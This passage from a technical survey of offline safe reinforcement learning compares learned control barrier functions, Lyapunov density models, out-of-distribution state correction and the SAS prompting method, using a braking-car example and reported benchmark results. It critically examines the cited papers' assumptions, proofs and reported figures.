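| Navigation by position: goal reached | 94.9% | 94.5% | 94.1% | 8.7% |
| Navigation by image: collisions | 29% | 11% | 0% | 12% |
| Navigation by image: goal reached | 95% | 73% | 90% | 97% |
| Swimmer: cost relative to limit | 1.49 | 2.34 | 0.59 | 5.1 |
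| Hopper: cost relative to limit | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 2.23 |

The Swimmer results show that a filter can make a controller less safe. The barrier without the conservative term raised the average cost by more than half, and Tabbara and Sibai suggest that the distribution shift is larger in this task. CCBF cut the cost by about 60% and only lowered the average reward from 0.32 to 0.30. Labelling every state reached by a random action as unsafe, instead of lowering its value gently, raised the cost to almost 7 times the limit.

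CCBF is meant to enforce a hard constraint, but it did not prevent all violations on the robots. Costs are divided by the limit of 20 violating steps per episode, so a cost of 0.59 means about 12 violations. One controller, BCQ-L, stayed above the limit on both robots even with the filter. Much of the average gain came from correcting poor controllers. A policy cloned from only the safe episodes, with no filter, had a cost of 0.12 on Swimmer and 0.03 on Hopper. Adding CCBF lowered the Swimmer cost to 0.03 but raised the Hopper cost to 0.05. FISOR had costs of 0.01 on Swimmer and 0.03 on Hopper but earned almost no reward.

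The image results come from 50 runs per controller, so a controller with no collisions could still have a true collision rate of up to about 6%. For the robots, Tabbara and Sibai chose the best penalty settings for each of three trained models, along with the best training checkpoints. They probably made these choices by running the filters in the simulator, which someone with only logged data could not do.

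The controller affected the results more than the theory predicts. With a simple controller that heads straight for the goal, CCBF had collisions in 4% of image runs and reached the goal in only 58%. Tabbara and Sibai explain that an unverified barrier violates the barrier condition for some state-action pairs, and the controller determines which of these pairs occur. A filter with an exact barrier can therefore protect any controller, but one with a fitted barrier has to be tested with the controller it will correct.

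### V-OCBF

Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *V-OCBF*, combine the filter with the reachability recursion from the previous section. The designer supplies a function ℓ(x) that is negative in violating states and measures the safety margin elsewhere. For the car, ℓ = d − 2. The barrier then satisfies

B(x) = min{ℓ(x), maxᵤ B(x′)}.

This is the earlier reachability equation with its signs reversed, so the car's exact solution is d − 2 − v²/10, the barrier used above. If the log contains the right transitions, the recursion computes the braking distance from them. It needs no dynamics model because it compares successive states, which is why the paper calls it "finite-difference".

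As with the earlier reachability methods, a constant can satisfy the equation, so training uses a discounted target:

(1 − γ)ℓ(x) + γ min{ℓ(x), B(x′)}.

The target uses only the logged next state, and expectile regression moves B towards its value under the safest logged actions, as in FISOR. Tayal and colleagues recommend an expectile of 0.9.

Tayal and colleagues also claim that the recursion guarantees one-step invariance. If B(x) ≥ 0, the equation implies that ℓ(x) ≥ 0, so there is no violation now, and that some action leads to a next state x′ with B(x′) ≥ 0. The same reasoning then applies at x′. The argument assumes an exact solution of the undiscounted equation and a maximum over all available actions. The filter also needs the exact rate of change of B for every action. They acknowledge that fitting errors, limited data and model error can break the guarantee.

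Discounting alone can have a large effect, because it mixes the present margin into a value that should depend on the smallest future margin. With γ = 0.99 and ten steps a second, exact discounted values would put the edge for a car moving at 20 m/s at about 37 m instead of 42 m. A car that brakes fully from 37 m crosses the 2 m line at about 7 m/s. With the same γ and a hundred steps a second, the edge would be at about 17 m. An expectile below 1 makes the barrier more conservative, which partly compensates, but there is no proof that the two errors cancel.

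V-OCBF uses a learned dynamics model at run time to compute how each action would change B. Tayal and colleagues don't use the model to train the barrier because it would have to predict the results of actions that the log does not contain. If actuator limits leave no action that satisfies the barrier condition, the filter's quadratic program allows a violation but penalizes it heavily to keep it as small as possible.

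### Tests of V-OCBF

The main test of V-OCBF uses a Dubins car with one obstacle and a log of 1,500 trajectories with random steering. Over 500 episodes for each of five random seeds, a behavior-cloned policy with the V-OCBF filter stayed safe in 98.3% of episodes, compared with 95.8% for FISOR, 93.6% for the same policy with CCBF, and 48.9% for the policy without a filter.

Several variants show where the improvement comes from:

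| Variant of V-OCBF | Safe episodes |
|---|---|
| Filter uses the true dynamics | 99.5% |
| Standard version | 98.3% |
| Dynamics model trained for a quarter of the usual steps | 96.3% |
| Expectile of 0.5 instead of 0.99 | 96.5% |
| Barrier trained through the learned dynamics | 94.6% |

Even with an expectile of 0.5, the method did better than CCBF and FISOR, so the recursion and the filter probably account for more of the gain than the expectile. With the true dynamics, the filter still failed in about one episode in 200, and these failures must come from the barrier or from the filter's discrete steps. When Tayal and colleagues added random noise to the steering, safety hardly changed. This is weak evidence about the effect of model error, because random noise tends to average out, whereas a model that overestimates the brakes is wrong in the same direction at every step.

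A boat test is harder, because a current of up to twice the boat's top speed can carry it into an obstacle. A boat that is safe now may therefore be unable to stay safe. V-OCBF kept 97.6% of episodes safe, compared with 88.4% for an ordinary neural barrier, 85.8% for FISOR and 54.1% for CPQ.

On simulated robots with speed limits, Tayal and colleagues report that their method had the fewest violations of all the methods compared. The expectile mainly affected reward. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 increased Hopper's reward from 97 to 770 with no violations. At 0.99, the reward fell to 527 and violations appeared, because the barrier gave too much weight to transitions that had turned out well by luck.

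These comparisons slightly favour V-OCBF because ℓ contains more information than labels do. On the robots, ℓ is the speed limit minus the current speed, so it measures how close each state is to a violation. A designer can compute ℓ from the log when the constraint is on a speed or a distance. If reviewers have only labelled states as safe or unsafe, ℓ is not available, but CCBF can still use the labels.

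### Verifying a learned barrier

Neither method certifies the trained network. Certifying it requires showing that the network satisfies the barrier conditions at every state in a region, including states between the data points.

*Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (Robey, Hu and colleagues, 2020) extends checks at individual states to a whole region using a Lipschitz constant L, a bound on how much B can change per unit of distance between states. If B is −1 at a checked state and L = 4, B is negative at every state less than 0.25 away. If every state in a region lies within ε of a checked state, and B is below zero by more than Lε at each checked state, then B is negative throughout the region.

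One method learns a barrier function B from a log that contains only safe behaviour. It places a small ball around each logged state and requires B to be negative in a thin shell around the combined balls, which keeps the certified set close to the data. Points in the shell need no logged actions, so a computer can generate them. Inside the certified set, the logged actions show that the barrier condition can be met at the logged states, and if the data are dense enough, it can also be met at the states in between.

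The requirements conflict to some extent. B must rise from negative in the shell to positive at the nearby data. If the distance is short, B must be steep, which makes L larger and requires denser samples. Robey and colleagues also assume known control-affine dynamics. *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations* (Lindemann, Robey and colleagues, 2021) allows errors in the dynamics and in the sensor model if the designer has bounds for both. The paper tests the approach on camera images in a driving simulator.

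Sampling the car's states densely enough is practical. At 20 m/s, B = d − 2 − v²/10 changes by at most about 4.1 per unit of state, counting a metre and a metre per second equally. With a margin of 1, every state needs a sample within about 0.24, which takes about 17,000 evenly spaced samples for distances up to 100 m and speeds up to 20 m/s. But *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) finds that the number of samples its own method needs still grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Hopper has 11, and the log that Tayal and colleagues used has 1.32 million transitions. Even if those transitions were evenly spaced, they would cover fewer than four values per variable. Robey and colleagues explicitly verified every condition for one problem, which had two dimensions.

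Real logs also cover states unevenly. Careful drivers produce thousands of nearly identical approaches and perhaps no record at 45 m and 20 m/s. A certificate based on their log cannot include that state, so a filter that lets the car reach it lets the car leave the certified region.

Other verification methods bound a network's output over whole regions of states instead of sampling individual points, as in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025). These bounds can establish what the network computes, but the barrier condition also depends on how the real system moves. If the dynamics come from a model fitted to the log, the result applies to the real system only as far as the designer can bound the model's error, including in states missing from the log.

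## Keeping the system where the data are

A learned model or barrier is least reliable in states missing from the log, so a designer can try to keep the system out of them. Methods that do this estimate how common each state-action pair is in the log and restrict the controller to the common ones. They need no cost label, energy function or specified safe set. Kang (2022), in *Keeping learning-based control safe by regulating distributional shift*, describes this approach as treating the training data distribution as the safety constraint.

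*Lyapunov Density Models* (Kang, Gradu and colleagues, 2022) defines precisely what it means to keep the system where the data are. Let P(s, a) be the density of the logged data at state s and action a. The pair is in-distribution if P(s, a) ≥ c, where the designer chooses the threshold c, and the controller should maintain this condition at every step. The condition concerns only how familiar the states are. Whether they are also harmless depends on the log, which matters for methods like that of Han and colleagues, who use density as a proxy for safety. Kang and colleagues add that a model can still be wrong in a familiar state.

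### Why one step is not enough

The simplest method checks the density of the next action. Suppose c = 0.1 and the controller can choose between two actions. Action 1 has density 0.4 but leads to a state where the best available action has density 0.05. Action 2 has density 0.2 and leads to states where the controller can keep the density at 0.3.

The density check allows both actions. If action 1 earns more reward, the controller takes it, and one step later every available action is below the threshold. A check that looks ahead allows only action 2, even though it appears half as often in the log as action 1. The braking car is in the same situation after it leaves the viability kernel but before it crosses the 2 m line. Kang calls such states "irrecoverable".

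Planning further ahead with the same check does not remove the problem. For any planning horizon, Kang and colleagues construct a log that defeats the planner even if it has the exact density and dynamics. The agent moves along a line of whole numbers, starting at 0, and earns more reward for moving right. For a horizon of ten steps, the log looks like this:

- Each step right from positions 0 to 9, and each step left from positions 0 to −9, makes up 1/22 of the data, or about 4.5%.
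- At −10, the agent always stands still, which makes up another 1/22.
- At 10, the last 1/22 is spread over many different actions. If there are 100, each makes up only about 0.05%.

The planner finds ten steps to the right that the log covers and takes the first. From position 1, its plan reaches the sparse end for the first time, but the log contains no step back to the left. A controller that plans over the whole future goes left and stays at −10.

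### Lyapunov functions

Control theory has a standard tool for guarantees over an unlimited future. A control Lyapunov function shows that a system can stay close to an equilibrium, a state in which some action keeps the system where it is. The function W assigns a number to each state and meets two requirements:

- W is 0 at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else.
- In every state, some action leads to a next state where W is no higher.

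W must also be continuous and grow without limit far from the equilibrium. The controller always has an action that keeps W from rising, so every set of the form W ≤ k is invariant. For example, if a car's state is only its speed v and the equilibrium is standing still, W = v² works. A car that starts at 10 m/s has W = 100, and its brakes can keep W at or below 100 forever.

### Lyapunov density models

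A Lyapunov density model applies this idea to a data distribution instead of a single point. It is a continuous function G(s, a) on the scale of negative log density, so rare situations have high values. It has to meet two conditions for every state s and action a, where s′ is the next state:

1. Some next action a′ satisfies G(s′, a′) ≤ G(s, a).
2. G(s, a) ≥ −log P(s, a).

Kang and colleagues prove that if a controller starts with G ≤ −log c, it can keep G within that limit forever, which prevents the density from falling below c. Condition 1 guarantees a suitable action at every step, and condition 2 ensures that the upper limit on G implies a lower limit on density. The theorem assumes that the state and action fully determine the next state.

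A large constant can meet both conditions, but it rejects every action unless c is tiny. The least restrictive choice is

G(s₀, a₀) = min over a₁, a₂, … of max over t ≥ 0 of −log P(s_t, a_t).

It gives the lowest density that the system has to pass through if the controller chooses its later actions as well as possible. This is the reachability value from earlier, with −log P in place of the violation function h. With natural logarithms, the two actions have these values:

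| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −log of its own density | 0.92 | 1.61 |
| −log of the best density afterwards | 3.00 | 1.20 |
| G, the larger of the two | 3.00 | 1.61 |
| Limit, −log 0.1 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| Allowed | no | yes |

The behaviour policy determines how much of the dense region passes this test. Kang and colleagues compare two logs from a simple system that spirals away from the origin if nothing acts on it. One log contains random actions centred on zero in every state. Its data are densest near zero action, where the system spirals outwards, so very little of the dense region is invariant. The other log comes from a noisy controller that steers the system back to the origin, and most of that log's dense region is invariant.

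### Learning the function from transitions

For that system, Kang and colleagues computed G on a grid of about four million cells in roughly a minute. Larger systems need a network. The learner first fits a density model, E(s, a) ≈ −log P(s, a), using a flow model, which turns simple noise into data-like samples through reversible steps and can therefore compute their density. It then repeats the update

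G(s, a) ← max{E(s, a), γ min over a′ of G(s′, a′)}.

If γ = 1 and G starts equal to E, exact updates never lower G, and G converges to the min-max value wherever that value is finite. In the example, one update raises G for action 1 from 0.92 to 3.00 and leaves G for action 2 at 1.61. The update uses the logged next state, so it needs no dynamics model.

With continuous actions, the learner cannot search for the exact minimum of G, so it trains a policy to find actions with low G. The log provides no targets for unlogged actions, and an estimate of G that is too low would make an unfamiliar action look familiar. The learner therefore adds a term that pushes G up on sampled actions, the reverse of the term in conservative Q-learning.

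At run time, a planner draws random actions, discards those with G above −log c and executes the remaining action with the highest predicted reward. The reward prediction uses a learned dynamics model. If no actions remain, the controller uses the policy trained to find low values of G.

Discounting weakens the look-ahead, as it does in FISOR. With γ below 1, a sparse state t steps ahead counts as −γᵗ log P. In the example, the density of 0.05 has a value of 3.00, which is over the limit of 2.30. With γ = 0.9, the discounted value falls below the limit when the state is three or more steps ahead, so the check allows action 1. With γ = 0.99, this happens when the state is 27 or more steps ahead. Kang and colleagues say that discounting treats distant densities as lower than they are, which would be cautious, but their formula treats densities below 1 as higher than they are.

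### The effect of approximation errors

The density model, the fitting of G and the discount all introduce errors. Kang and colleagues bound the average error of G over the logged data after K updates by

R·ε/(1 − γ) + γᴷ·M.

Here ε is the largest average fitting error in any one update, and M is the largest difference between E and the exact discounted G. R, the recoverability, is the largest factor by which the system can raise its density from any starting point in the data. If it can move from a density of 0.001 to 0.1, R is at least 100. With R = 100, ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.9, the first term is 1, which corresponds to a factor of about 2.7 in density. With γ = 0.99, the term is 10, which corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. Rare states from which the system can easily return to common ones therefore make the bound worse, although they are not a problem in practice.

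A second result covers control. Suppose that the learned G of the first action is within the limit, and that the density model's error in log P never exceeds ε_p. After enough updates, some sequence of later actions keeps

log P(s_t, a_t) ≥ γ⁻ᵗ·[log c − R·ε·exp(ε_p)/(c(1 − γ))] − ε_p.

Even with no fitting errors, the guarantee weakens over time. With c = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, it ensures a density of only about 0.002 after 100 steps. Kang and colleagues also give a version for γ = 1 that does not weaken, but it applies only if the density model and G become nearly equal after a limited number of steps. If that takes 20 steps, with R = 100 and c = 0.1, ε must be about 0.00005 to guarantee a density of 0.037.

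The theorem shows that a good sequence of actions exists, but not that the learned policy will find it. It also assumes discrete states, each with its own probability. For continuous states, Kang and colleagues can only bound the size of the region where the error is large. They still show an advantage over the plain density check, for which their analysis gives no guarantee beyond the planning horizon.

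### Control experiments

Kang and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks. A one-legged robot, Hopper, had to reach target positions, a lunar lander had to land on a pad, and a controller had to keep a patient's blood glucose near 140 by giving insulin. The logs contained about 8.5 million, 1.65 million and 1 million transitions, respectively. The planner looked only one step ahead, so only G could account for later steps. γ was 1 for the first two tasks and 0.9 for glucose.

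Kang and colleagues compared the Lyapunov density model with a plain density check, a limit on the disagreement among five dynamics models, and no constraint. They found the best threshold for each method by running the controllers in the simulator. At those thresholds, the Lyapunov density model gave the highest reward on all three tasks. The unconstrained planner rarely succeeded. These results come from five training runs per task.

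Two of the three tests also used safety information beyond the estimated density. For Hopper and the lunar lander, the researchers manually assigned a low density to points where logged episodes ended early, to make training more robust. Hopper episodes end early when the robot falls, so these points act as failure labels. The glucose test relied on the estimated density alone, and it was the smallest problem, with two state variables and one action.

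### In-distribution barrier functions

*In-Distribution Barrier Functions* (Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues, 2023) avoids the recursion by assuming more about the log. The person who supplies the log decides what counts as safe, and the method assumes that every demonstration is safe and contains no state from which failure is already unavoidable, even if the recording stops before the failure. A recording that ends with the car at 30 m and 20 m/s would violate this assumption.

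From such a log they train a barrier function B for the kind of safety filter described in the previous section. If training used only safe examples, a network could simply make B positive everywhere, so the method generates its own negative examples:

1. It clones the logged behaviour with a network that gives a probability density over actions in each state.
2. At each logged state, it draws random actions and keeps those whose density under the clone is below a threshold.
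3. It uses a dynamics model to predict where each of these unlikely actions leads after one step, and labels the resulting state out-of-distribution.

Training then makes B positive at logged states and negative at the generated ones, and requires every logged action to satisfy the barrier condition. Because the method simulates only one step, the generated states lie close to the data, which helps the network place the boundary.

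However, an unusual action can lead to a common state. If no logged driver brakes hard at 100 m and 20 m/s, full braking there for a tenth of a second is an unlikely action, but it takes the car to about 98 m and 19.5 m/s, a state that slightly slower drivers may often pass through. The method still labels this state out-of-distribution, while the logged examples nearby raise B again. *Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Projective Quasimetric Planning* (2025) generates negative examples without using actions. It spreads artificial states throughout the region around the data and trains a classifier to separate them from the logged ones, but filling that region becomes harder with every added dimension.

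Castañeda and colleagues tested their filter on two simulated tasks with camera images, which an autoencoder compressed into a few numbers. In one, a robot had to cross a room with an obstacle in the middle. In the other, a car drove around a square corridor with a controller that always commanded it to go straight. The collision figures are the share of time spent in collision or, for the robot, outside the room. Intervention is the total squared change the filter made to the commands.

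| Filter | Robot: collisions | Robot: intervention | Car: collisions | Car: intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.72% | 0 | 81.00% | 0 |
| In-distribution barrier | 0.28% | 109 | 1.56% | 278 |
| Density check, loose | 35.60% | 86 | 21.94% | 714 |
| Density check, strict | 2.48% | 189 | 8.78% | 751 |
| Model disagreement, best setting | 42.88% | 53 | 78.60% | 43 |

The barrier had fewer collisions than the strict density check and changed the commands less. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the density check, which let the original command through whenever none of 200 random actions passed. A controller in a dead end would then drive straight on, whereas Kang and colleagues gave their density check a backup policy.

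The robot's log also suited the method. The researchers generated it with random actions and discarded every trajectory that hit the obstacle or left the room. The actions missing near the obstacle were therefore mostly dangerous, and low density carried much the same information as a collision label. A log of skilled operators also lacks many harmless actions, which may help explain why in-distribution barriers did poorly in most of Tabbara and Sibai's tests. However, the filter still worked well for the car, whose log came from a human driver.

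Castañeda and colleagues state that they cannot guarantee that any set is invariant. Training encourages the barrier conditions at only a finite number of points, so there is no theoretical guarantee that the filter keeps the system in-distribution.

### Returning to the data

A gust of wind or a push can move a system into states the data don't cover, even if its controller chose every action carefully. Out-of-distribution (OOD) state correction trains a policy to bring the system back. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression* (2024) describes the usual approach. The learner adds noise to a logged state s to create an unfamiliar state ŝ, then trains the policy to choose actions in ŝ that lead back to states like those in the log. State Deviation Correction (SDC), a 2022 method, predicts the next state with a dynamics model and matches it to the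 states that normally follow s. According to the 2024 paper, plain correction can lead to suboptimal behaviour. The log may include states where the system's operators were doing badly, and the policy gains little by returning to them.

*Variational OOD State Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Jiang and Tan, 2026) lets the policy return to any region where the data are dense, instead of to particular states. Its method, density-aware safety perception (DASP), favours actions whose next state has a high density in the logged data. One network encodes a state and action as a short code, a second encodes the next state, and a decoder reconstructs the next state from the code. Training makes the two codes agree, so the same model can predict the next state and estimate a lower bound on the logarithm of its density.

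The policy then maximises

Q(s, a) + α·R(ŝ, a),

where the first action is the policy's choice in the logged state and the second its choice in the noisy one. R is the density score, clipped at a threshold τ because the aim is sufficient density and not the highest possible. The weight α worked best at 0.05 or 0.1, depending on the robot. At 100, Halfcheetah's score fell from 70.4 to 51.6.

R covers only the next state. In the two-action example, DASP could detect the sparse region after action 1, but it could miss the same region two steps away. In this respect it is closer to the plain density check than to a Lyapunov density model.

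Jiang and colleagues measured reward and recovery but not cost. Over 15 logs from three simulated robots, DASP averaged 89.0, where 100 is expert level, and the best competitor, OSR-10, averaged 86.2. OSR-10 also corrects states but uses a separately trained dynamics model. To test recovery, the researchers pushed the robots into unfamiliar states. The table shows scores without pushes and with the strongest pushes, and the percentage drop between them. RORL is an offline method designed to be robust to disturbances.

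| Robot | DASP | OSR-10 | RORL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfcheetah | 70.4 → 54.6 (−22%) | 67.1 → 50.8 (−24%) | 66.8 → 35.4 (−47%) |
| Hopper | 108.6 → 89.5 (−18%) | 105.5 → 94.7 (−10%) | 104.8 → 82.1 (−22%) |
| Walker2d | 108.6 → 89.1 (−18%) | 102.0 → 88.6 (−13%) | 102.4 → 71.8 (−30%) |

The paper reports smaller drops for DASP (20.5%, 15.8% and 14.4%), but these are inconsistent with the scores it reports without pushes. On the recalculated figures, OSR-10 lost less than DASP on two of the three robots. Both recovered better than RORL, so training on noisy states seems to help. However, there is little evidence that the density score makes recovery more reliable than the older approach.

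Jiang and colleagues also checked whether the score separates "safe" from "unsafe" actions. On Halfcheetah, actions from a well-trained policy scored 0.64 and random actions scored 0.38. But this only shows that random actions lead to less familiar states, since nobody had labelled any of the actions as harmful.

Other recent methods put density into the reward. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) gives each state and action a score U that is 0 in dense data and rises away from it, then subtracts

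λ·(2 − 1.5/(1 + U))·U

from the reward. At U = 1 the penalty is 1.25λ, and at U = 4 it is 6.8λ. Because the penalty is part of the reward, the value function carries it back to earlier actions, so this method looks further ahead than DASP. But it is a price and not a limit. With λ = 1, the policy will still take an action with U = 1 if it gains more than 1.25 in reward.

*Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices* (2025) uses a density penalty to learn a policy for weaning patients off devices that support their circulation. It uses density because some uncertainty estimates are high wherever outcomes vary, even if the log contains thousands of similar cases, and penalising them would keep the policy away from well-understood states. The method measures the amount of nearby data and compares it with a threshold. *Generative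 OOD-regularized Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) tests several generative density models for the same purpose, partly on medical data, and bounds the loss in performance in terms of the error in the density estimate. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) trains two diffusion models, one of logged actions and one of logged states, and uses them to classify unfamiliar actions and regularise them selectively.

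### Choosing the density threshold

None of these methods determines from the log how much density is enough. Kang and colleagues leave the threshold c to the user and show its effect on Hopper by setting it at different percentiles of the logged data. At the lowest setting, the planner exploited errors in its model and the robot fell over. At the 50th percentile, which rejects half of the logged state-action pairs, the robot hopped to the target. At the 100th, it stayed in-distribution by standing still, but did not accomplish the task.

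Percentiles are easier to interpret than raw densities, which depend on the units. Recording a distance in centimetres instead of metres divides every density by 100 and adds about 4.6 to every −log P. Without discounting, the designer can shift the limit by the same amount and get the same decisions. Discounting makes the shift affect near and distant states differently, so changing the units can change which actions pass.

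As with the threshold in Monotone Viability Learning, a threshold set at a high percentile can exclude rare but necessary actions. If emergency braking makes up 1% of a log, a threshold at the fifth percentile could exclude all of it. A designer can check for this by examining which actions the threshold rejects in held-out episodes. Those episodes are less useful for detecting a threshold that is too low, because they contain few examples from the sparse regions where the model's errors are likely to be largest.

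## When staying close to the data prevents harm

A density threshold reliably prevents harm only if the people recorded in the log behaved safely in the states they visited most.

### The missing premise

A controller that always keeps state-action pairs above the density threshold avoids all violations only if no pair above the threshold is a violation. If that condition holds, a Lyapunov density model, which adds look-ahead to the density check, defines an invariant safe set. A check that looks only one step ahead also requires that the system can still avoid harm from every dense state.

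A log of states and actions cannot establish either premise, and Kang and colleagues don't claim that it can. They contrast their work with methods that enforce physical safety constraints, and say their own goal is to keep learned controllers reliable. In their experiments they did use failures, such as a robot falling over, to estimate how often a controller had left the data, because the logged points were concentrated in states where nothing had failed. The link between density and safety in those tests therefore came from the choice of log.

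### Two logs for the braking car

In the first log, every driver approaches the wall at 20 m/s, starts braking at about 102 m, slows at a steady 2 m/s² and stops on the 2 m line. The records lie close to the curve d = 2 + v²/4. At 10 m/s these drivers are 27 m from the wall, but the viability kernel begins at 12 m for that speed, so the states in between are safe but missing from the log. A car doing 10 m/s at 60 m is safer still, but the log doesn't include that state either, because nobody drove that slowly so far from the wall.

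A controller that has to stay in the dense set must therefore copy the cautious drivers' approach almost exactly. It cannot brake later than they did or slow down early for a queue. Lowering the threshold hardly helps, because the true density is zero in the states that those actions lead to. The premise holds for this log, but the restriction reduces the controller's performance.

The second log has 100 drivers. Ten drive as before, and the other 90 hold 20 m/s until they are 30 m from the wall, then brake fully. As the first section showed, those 90 hit the wall at 10 m/s. With ten records a second, the log contains about 45 records per metre at 30 m and 20 m/s, where a crash is already unavoidable. The ten careful drivers pass the 30 m mark at 10.6 m/s and leave about nine records per metre. Any threshold between the two densities accepts the state in which a crash is unavoidable and rejects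 the safe one.

Looking ahead may not help. If the recording continues after the crash, it contains 90 wrecked cars standing against the wall, which is one of the densest states in the log and one the system can stay in forever. A Lyapunov density model would give the doomed states a good value because they lead through dense states to this one. If the recording stops at the impact, the result depends on how the designer treats the end of an episode. Kang and colleagues assigned a low density to early endings in two of their tasks. Doing the same here would make the doomed states unattractive, but only because someone had marked the crashes.

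Both logs can cover their drivers' behavior very well. More data from the same 90 drivers would only make the dense set a more accurate record of driving that leads to crashes.

### SAS: a safe prompt from imagined trajectories

Han and colleagues' SAS (Self-Alignment for Safety, AISTATS 2026) relies on the link between density and safety. It is meant to make a transformer already trained on a log safer without changing its parameters. The idea comes from language models, whose behaviour users can change by putting examples in the prompt. In SAS, the prompt is a short sequence of states and actions.

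The transformer predicts actions, and an added decoder predicts the next state, so together they can generate imagined trajectories, or rollouts. From these, Han and colleagues estimate the occupancy of each state-action pair, the expected discounted number of steps that the policy spends there:

ρ̂(s, a) = Σ γᵗ⁻¹ P(s_t = s, a_t = a).

The energy of a state-action pair is E(s, a) = −log ρ̂(s, a), so rare pairs have high energy. Kang and colleagues fit their density to the logged data, whereas ρ̂ describes the behavior the transformer predicts for itself under its own model of the world.

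SAS chooses the prompt in two stages:

1. From the actual starting state, it generates N rollouts and finds the highest energy in each. It selects the rollout with the lowest peak and takes the K state-action pairs that end at this peak as a provisional prompt.
2. With the provisional prompt in place, it generates M more rollouts. It selects the one with the most steps on which a Lyapunov function, described below, does not rise. The K pairs that end at this rollout's peak form the final prompt.

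The standard settings are five rollouts per stage and a prompt of five pairs. The transformer then controls the real system with this prompt placed before the starting state, and no filter checks its actions during the run. The version without cost information has a context of 20 steps, but episodes can last 1,000, so the prompt would soon drop out of the context unless the software keeps it there.

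Han and colleagues interpret the prompt as evidence about which "skill" the transformer should use. They argue that a long enough prompt from a safe policy leaves that policy as the only plausible candidate. This holds only if the candidate policies are distinguishable and the prompt length grows without limit, and a prompt of five pairs is far from that limit.

### From density to cost

To connect occupancy with safety, Han and colleagues start from a budget d on expected discounted cost. That cost is the sum of ρ(s, a)·c(s, a) over all pairs, and no single cost exceeds C_max. They also define a coverage constant D_conc, the smallest number for which the optimal policy's estimated occupancy never exceeds D_conc times the density of the log. From these they obtain what they call a conservative sufficient condition for meeting the budget:

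ρ̂(s, a) ≥ d / (C_max · D_conc).

This condition does not exclude dense regions that are costly, because it sets a lower limit on occupancy, while keeping cost down requires an upper limit on the occupancy of costly pairs. Suppose that each step costs 0 or 1, the budget is 5 and D_conc is 10. Every pair with an occupancy of at least 0.5 then meets the condition. A policy that spends eight discounted steps in one costly pair meets it at that pair, but its cost is at least 8, which is over the budget.

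The appendix fills the gap by dividing the pairs into low-cost and high-cost ones and assuming that every high-cost pair has an occupancy of at most d/C_max, which is 5 in the example, and that every low-cost pair has at least that occupancy. This assumption ensures that the cost budget is met. It expresses the premise that dense data are safe data as an inequality, which the second car log violates.

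Even with this assumption, the two thresholds don't match. A costly pair with an occupancy of 3 satisfies both the appendix's upper limit of 5 and the main text's lower limit of 0.5. Poorer coverage increases D_conc, which lowers the main text's threshold and lets more costly pairs through.

### Three versions of the safe set

The Lyapunov function in SAS is the peak energy on the best available course minus the energy of the present pair:

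G_SAS(s, a) = min over policies of max over t′ of [E(s_t′, a_t′) − E(s, a)].

A Lyapunov density model gives the lowest density that lies ahead. G_SAS subtracts the present energy, so it gives how far the density must fall below its present level, and a pair that is already rare can get a low value.

The main text defines the safe set as G_SAS ≤ −log(d/(C_max·D_conc)). In the conference presentation, Han and colleagues define it as G_SAS ≤ 0. The proof of the safety bound limits the energy itself, with c₁ ≤ E ≤ c₂. The table applies these definitions to the two actions from the previous section and to a third that starts from a very rare pair. It uses a density limit of 0.1 (an energy of 2.30) and a c₁ low enough to have no effect.

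| Density now, then lowest density later | Main text | Presentation | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, then 0.05 | accepted | rejected | rejected |
| 0.2, then 0.3 | accepted | accepted | accepted |
| 0.01, then 0.05 | accepted | accepted | rejected |

A Lyapunov density model is meant to exclude the action in the first row, but the main text's definition allows it. The presentation's definition puts pairs with G_SAS above 0 outside the safe set, but one of the two indicators that SAS is supposed to maximise equals 1 when G_SAS is above 0.

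The second stage is also hard to reconcile with its purpose. The proof uses a single peak value for the whole trajectory, so G_SAS falls exactly when energy rises. Taken literally, a rollout with energies 1, 2 and 3 gets the full score and one with energies 3, 2 and 1 gets zero, although the second moves towards familiar pairs. Removing this stage raised cost in all three tasks where Han and colleagues tried it, so the stage seems to help, but the theory doesn't explain why.

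### The probability bound

The main theorem limits the probability that the selected rollout leaves the safe set to at most

(mean energy / c₂)^(N·T) + exp(−2Mκ²(c₂ − c₁)² / (T·L²)).

The mean energy is the average over logged pairs, T is the number of steps in a rollout, L is the largest change in G_SAS between successive steps, and κ is a scaling constant. The event concerns an imagined trajectory and does not involve cost. It does not cover the real trajectory, which can differ because the learned model is wrong or the environment has changed.

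The first term is useful only if the mean energy is below c₂. With five rollouts of 100 steps and c₂ = 2.5, the term is practically zero for a mean of 2 but more than 300 million for a mean of 2.6. The second term grows as rollouts get longer. With c₂ − c₁ = 2, κ = L = 1, T = 100 and the standard five rollouts, it is 0.67, and reducing it below 0.01 would take 58 rollouts. It is negligible for rollouts of three steps, but then the bound covers only those three steps.

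The proof also has gaps. The first term of its bound is the probability that every pair in every rollout has an energy above c₂, but a single such pair is enough for a rollout to leave the set. If 5% of pairs are above c₂ and all pairs are independent, a 100-step rollout has a 0.6% chance of staying below the limit, so even the best of five would usually leave. The proof avoids this by assuming that c₂ exceeds the lowest peak energy among the rollouts. It also treats the pairs as independent samples from the log, though Han and colleagues say that weaker conditions would give similar bounds. The second term comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the probability that a count strays far from its expected value, and the proof applies it as if the expected number of violations were zero.

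According to the formula, more rollouts in the first stage should help. In the experiments, raising N from 5 to 100 made little difference overall and increased cost in one of the three tasks.

### What SAS achieved

Han and colleagues tested SAS on twelve Safety Gymnasium tasks, in which a simulated robot must reach a goal, push a box or press buttons while avoiding hazards. They used two transformers, one trained without cost labels and the other a Constrained Decision Transformer, which takes a cost target. Costs in the table are divided by the limit and averaged over limits of 20, 40 and 80.

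| Controller | Reward | Cost | Episodes with any violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-blind transformer | 0.374 | 1.242 | 89.3% |
| with a random imagined prompt | 0.392 | 1.125 | 90.0% |
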